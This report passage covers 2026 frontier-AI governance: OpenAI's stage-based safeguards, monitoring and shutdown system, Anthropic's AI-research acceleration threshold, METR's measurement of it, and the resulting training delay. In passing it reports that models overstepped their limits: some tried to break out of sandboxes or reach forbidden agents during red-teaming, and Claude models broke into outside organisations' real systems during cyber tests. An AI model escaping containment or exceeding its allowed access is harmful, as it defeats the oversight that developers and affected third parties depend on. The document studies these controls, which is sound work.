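| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes | Isolation without live internet access, and monitoring |
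| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work | Alignment, limits on what it can do, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and system-level controls, as access widens |

OpenAI relies least on alignment in the research stage, because that is when it has the least evidence about how the model behaves. Employees can later give a model access to the internet, the company's messages and its code, which makes containment harder and makes safety depend more on how the model tends to behave. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment or to contact agents they should not be able to reach.

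OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It has also built Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. Under the targets from August, most of the delay in stopping a workload would come before the command, while people decide whether an alert is real.

OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, "may" review these decisions. The 2025 framework made the same group responsible for judging whether safeguards were sufficient. The wording may be looser because there are more decisions once every stage has its own review, but it leaves unclear which ones the group will review.

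### The rewritten framework

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. It does not seem to have published the revision by 9 November. Its *Safety* page listed no new framework among the previous month's publications, and the company still used the old levels when it rated GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The requirements for a Critical model are therefore spread over several blog posts, which OpenAI can change more easily than a framework with a change log.

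It is also uncertain who is doing the work. OpenAI's 2023 framework assigned a Preparedness team to test the limits of the company's models and report on them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a different kind of threshold, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed for the whole industry in December. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve.

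The limits would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. Developers can measure this while a model is still in training, long before anyone plans a release. But perplexity measures general ability and is a poor measure of hacking skill. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

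The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind competitors. It cites its own pause, which it made without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards and which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Whether the focus on release left training uncovered

Much of OpenAI's system has been tied to the release of models. It tests models before deployment and publishes its findings with each frontier release. At the High capability level, most required safeguards had to be ready only before external release. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with the law, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases where a model might evade oversight.

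The best evidence that internal tests needed safeguards too comes from the Hugging Face incident in July. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it then used for customers would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to its own tests. Also in July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited use.

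The framework did address internal risks, however. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had praised the 2023 version for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The 2025 version required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at the High cybersecurity level, and safeguards throughout development at Critical. Before July, OpenAI was also monitoring its largest RL runs, which the High level did not clearly require. OpenAI says it chose what to monitor based on where it saw the most risk. If so, the gap came more from ranking the risks wrongly than from focusing too much on release.

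The framework had no clear rule for tests of models below Critical. A test is neither a release nor large-scale internal use, but it can be one of the riskier things a company does with a model, because testers trying to find out how dangerous the model is want it to refuse as little as possible and give it the best tools available. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models behind the July incident were below that level, and the rule on safeguards during development did not yet apply to them.

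Anthropic's policy had always applied its security standard to models before release, but its cybersecurity tests also went wrong when Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. In their frameworks, both companies treated tests mainly as a way to measure danger and paid much less attention to the danger of running them.

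## Anthropic's AI research threshold of November 2026 and the delayed training run

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI, which can happen inside a company before any release. On 10 November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold. Less than three weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model. Nothing published so far shows that the threshold caused the delay.

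### Two ways to meet the threshold

The February 2026 rewrite replaced Anthropic's two levels for AI research with a single threshold, which the company reworded in April and July. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company can reach the threshold in two ways.

One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on the pace of improvement across models. Anthropic meets the threshold if it makes two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, under these conditions:

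1. It compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. It also compares the pace with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help.
3. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

If *r* is the current pace and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the two baselines, a strict reading requires:

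*r* ≥ 2 × the larger of *b*₁ and *b*₂

Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it. Expecting it matters because, as Zinner points out, benchmark scores improve only after researchers have done the work that produced the better model, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling what each employee produces. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Progress did not speed up nearly as much, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for results.

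### METR's measurement of the pace

Anthropic measures its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. To find the acceleration, researchers plot the scores of successive models over time and compare two slopes:

acceleration = slope since October 2025 / slope before October 2025

METR worked on this question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and AI use. It also interviewed about fifteen people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

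The estimates of the acceleration vary with the models and the method:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's index including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
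| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from public models how close Anthropic is to its threshold.

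Even with the extra models, the index can't show whether the company has doubled its pace, because 2 is well inside METR's interval. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rise look larger. If the right baseline were 20 percent faster, for example, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much models have improved at other work. Anthropic's measure could also be too low, because automating more of the research could speed it up further.

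METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. These figures make the choice of baseline important. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI explains 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI has made progress faster by a factor of:

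2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

By that calculation, Anthropic would have doubled its historical pace without doubling the pace it would have had without AI. METR did not make this calculation, and its 80 percent figure was a guess. Anthropic may apply the comparison more loosely, since its policy requires only that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling.

Staff surveys were less useful. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR had already concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse.

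METR also looked for anything that would stop the trend, which bears on the policy's fourth condition. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that nothing it saw would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that then do the same. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. It also learned that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and was not yet making the most important contributions on its own.

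### The August report and the redactions

Anthropic wrote in its public August Risk Report that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators, which are signs that appear before benchmark scores rise.

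"Less than two" is accurate for a figure of 1.97, but it gives readers little idea how close the figure is to two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and said the public report understated the acceleration. The wording matters because crossing the threshold changes what the company has to do.

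METR's researchers did not all agree about whether Anthropic had crossed the AI research threshold. Most of the people at METR and Anthropic who worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not by 15 July, the date the report covers, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had. After reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

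Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to make these redactions, provided METR could disclose them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

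McCandlish's argument is stronger for the techniques behind the speedup than for simple totals, such as how much Anthropic expects future models to speed up its work. METR said redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things, and Anthropic relied on such forecasts in its own determination a few days later.

### Two documents a day apart

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and amended its prospectus for investors on 10 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 as variants of the same underlying model, with Mythos available only to vetted organisations.

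In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, but it based this finding on its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on its observations of current ones.

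The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the prospectus covers the company's pace of research. Anthropic can conclude that Mythos 5.2 can't replace its staff and hasn't shown a doubling, and still expect later models to bring one.

The prospectus changed twice in about two weeks:

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
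| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before; it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold and was still assessing the data and what followed from it |

Anthropic made the determination before it could demonstrate the danger, just as it had protected Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it was sure that the model needed that protection. Outsiders had more to examine with Opus 4 because it was an existing model that they could test. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

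Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the most important finding under its safety policy that year reached the public through a financial filing. This may have made the disclosure more careful, since American law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, whereas Anthropic mostly judges its own compliance with its safety policy. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to mention fast progress. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) notes that the disclosures supported the company's claim to a technical lead as well as warning investors about new safety constraints.

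### What Anthropic has to do at the threshold

Since the February rewrite, meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training. Its plans for this stage are modest, and most were already goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The table compares these plans with the date of the determination, 10 November.

| Plan | Progress | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | Done on 6 October | 5 weeks |
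| Carry out ambitious security research | Two projects done or "broadly achieved" by October | About 6 weeks |
| Assess alignment systematically, with interpretability and adversarial testing | Regular assessments in place, but less adversarial testing than planned | Partly ready |
| Record critical AI development and search the records for threats | Open on 19 October, due on 1 January 2027 | Minus 7 weeks if finished on the target date |
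| Publish Risk Reports and get outside reviews | Already under way | Ready |

Anthropic warned investors that, as Claude does more of its research, the organisation might lose sight of processes that people would then struggle to understand or control. The planned records that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything" are intended to reduce this risk. They are late, although they address the risk more directly than the other items do. Anthropic's February forecast put the threshold in early 2027 at the soonest, which left little room for error.

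Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on its competitors and cover only models past this threshold. Since the determination is based on expected models, Anthropic could argue that the promises don't yet cover any existing model. Whether they apply matters more for the next model, whose training Anthropic then postponed.

According to 杨, Anthropic said in the 2 November prospectus that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control.

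### The delay, the staff and the two-week wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the world should not stop AI development but should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Anthropic presents its own measures as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily.

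Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for users. The moves make the delay more credible, because these employees would otherwise be improving the models.

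Some of the work goes beyond the plans in Anthropic's policy. The company built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Before using major new training methods, it also intends to check whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models.

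Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before anyone may use it for research that makes future models more capable. Staff can use the model for security, alignment and other safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use, so safety researchers get a short head start. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

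A rough calculation shows how much these waits could slow research. Suppose a company finishes a better model every six weeks, about the rate at which Anthropic finished Models 2 to 4. If research stopped completely during a wait of *w* days, each cycle of *T* days would take *T* + *w* days, and the pace would fall to *T* / (*T* + *w*) of its former level.

| Wait | Pace compared with no wait |
|---|---|
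| 14 days | 75 percent |
| 60 days | 41 percent |
| 90 days | 32 percent |

The real slowdown would be much smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Its size depends on how much better the new model is at research. The wait would slow research most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, the situation Anthropic's threshold is meant to identify. While AI remains mainly an assistant, a two-week wait will probably slow research only a little.

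### Whether the threshold caused the delay

Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern that one had occurred. He described it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard. This rules out a cause like the Hugging Face attack, which set off much of OpenAI's work, but the threshold could still have been a cause. In the opening of his essay, he attributes the new steps to the speed of progress and his belief in the five principles, and does not mention the threshold. Mathur's account of the steps does not mention it either.

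The timing is consistent with a link between the threshold and the delay. Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold in the month it had planned to start training. On 5 November McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, together with new steps to strengthen safety and security, so he at least treated the two subjects as related. The policy's plans for this stage and the measures of 30 November also both include better security, monitoring and alignment work.

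However, the policy did not call for a delay, a waiting period or the transfer of 100 people. Amodei had called for a slower pace on 12 September, two months before the determination, and had already started moving staff. More likely, Anthropic's leaders saw research accelerating and responded with both the determination and the delay. They might have done much the same without a formal threshold, but the policy gave them a reason to measure the acceleration carefully and submit their August estimate to an outside check.

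Anthropic's prospectus suggests that its leaders had not decided to slow down alone. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he took the first version to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the industry did. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic did warn investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious rivals. A six-week delay is a small departure from the position Mowshowitz described, though Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

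The delay also leaves Amodei more discretion than the original if-then commitment, under which a missing safeguard would have stopped training until it was ready. He chose the new date and can move it again in either direction. He now wants legislators to set the stricter rule by banning companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because one careless company could endanger everyone.

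### Objections to Amodei's plan

Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law, including Amodei's view that it should not stop American states from going further or weaken companies' liability for harm. His main objection is that Amodei says companies can build AI safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find out in time. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which gives this objection some force.

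He also thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, and that leading the field in order to raise standards therefore mostly encourages others to race. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the field. His argument depends on other companies copying the precautions as readily as they copy the models.

Mowshowitz's more practical worry is enforcement, since a company could evade a law on risk assessments by writing a report that met its terms but told readers little. He notes that Anthropic already wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI safety law alongside its own policy. He also says that Anthropic and OpenAI, to protect their trade secrets, have given embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. METR's investigation was separate from the embedded evaluator programme, but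 its redactions show the same problem.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to Infocom, Altman and Brockman argue that alignment alone is not enough, because even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The companies could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far to go.

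OpenAI would limit how capable a model is, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns how quickly models improve. A company making steady progress could reach OpenAI's first limit without ever doubling its pace, and a company with weaker models could double its pace long before reaching that limit. OpenAI's approach therefore addresses the danger that people won't be able to understand a model, while Anthropic's addresses the danger that they won't have enough time to test it.

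OpenAI's measure, perplexity, can be taken during training, so it could give an earlier warning than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had to forecast. But perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains can make a model a much better researcher, and Anthropic's threshold should eventually reflect them.

Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training and release, while OpenAI's proposal does not specify enforcement. Without an enforcer, a company that reached a shared limit before its safeguards were ready would face the same choice Anthropic faced before its February rewrite.
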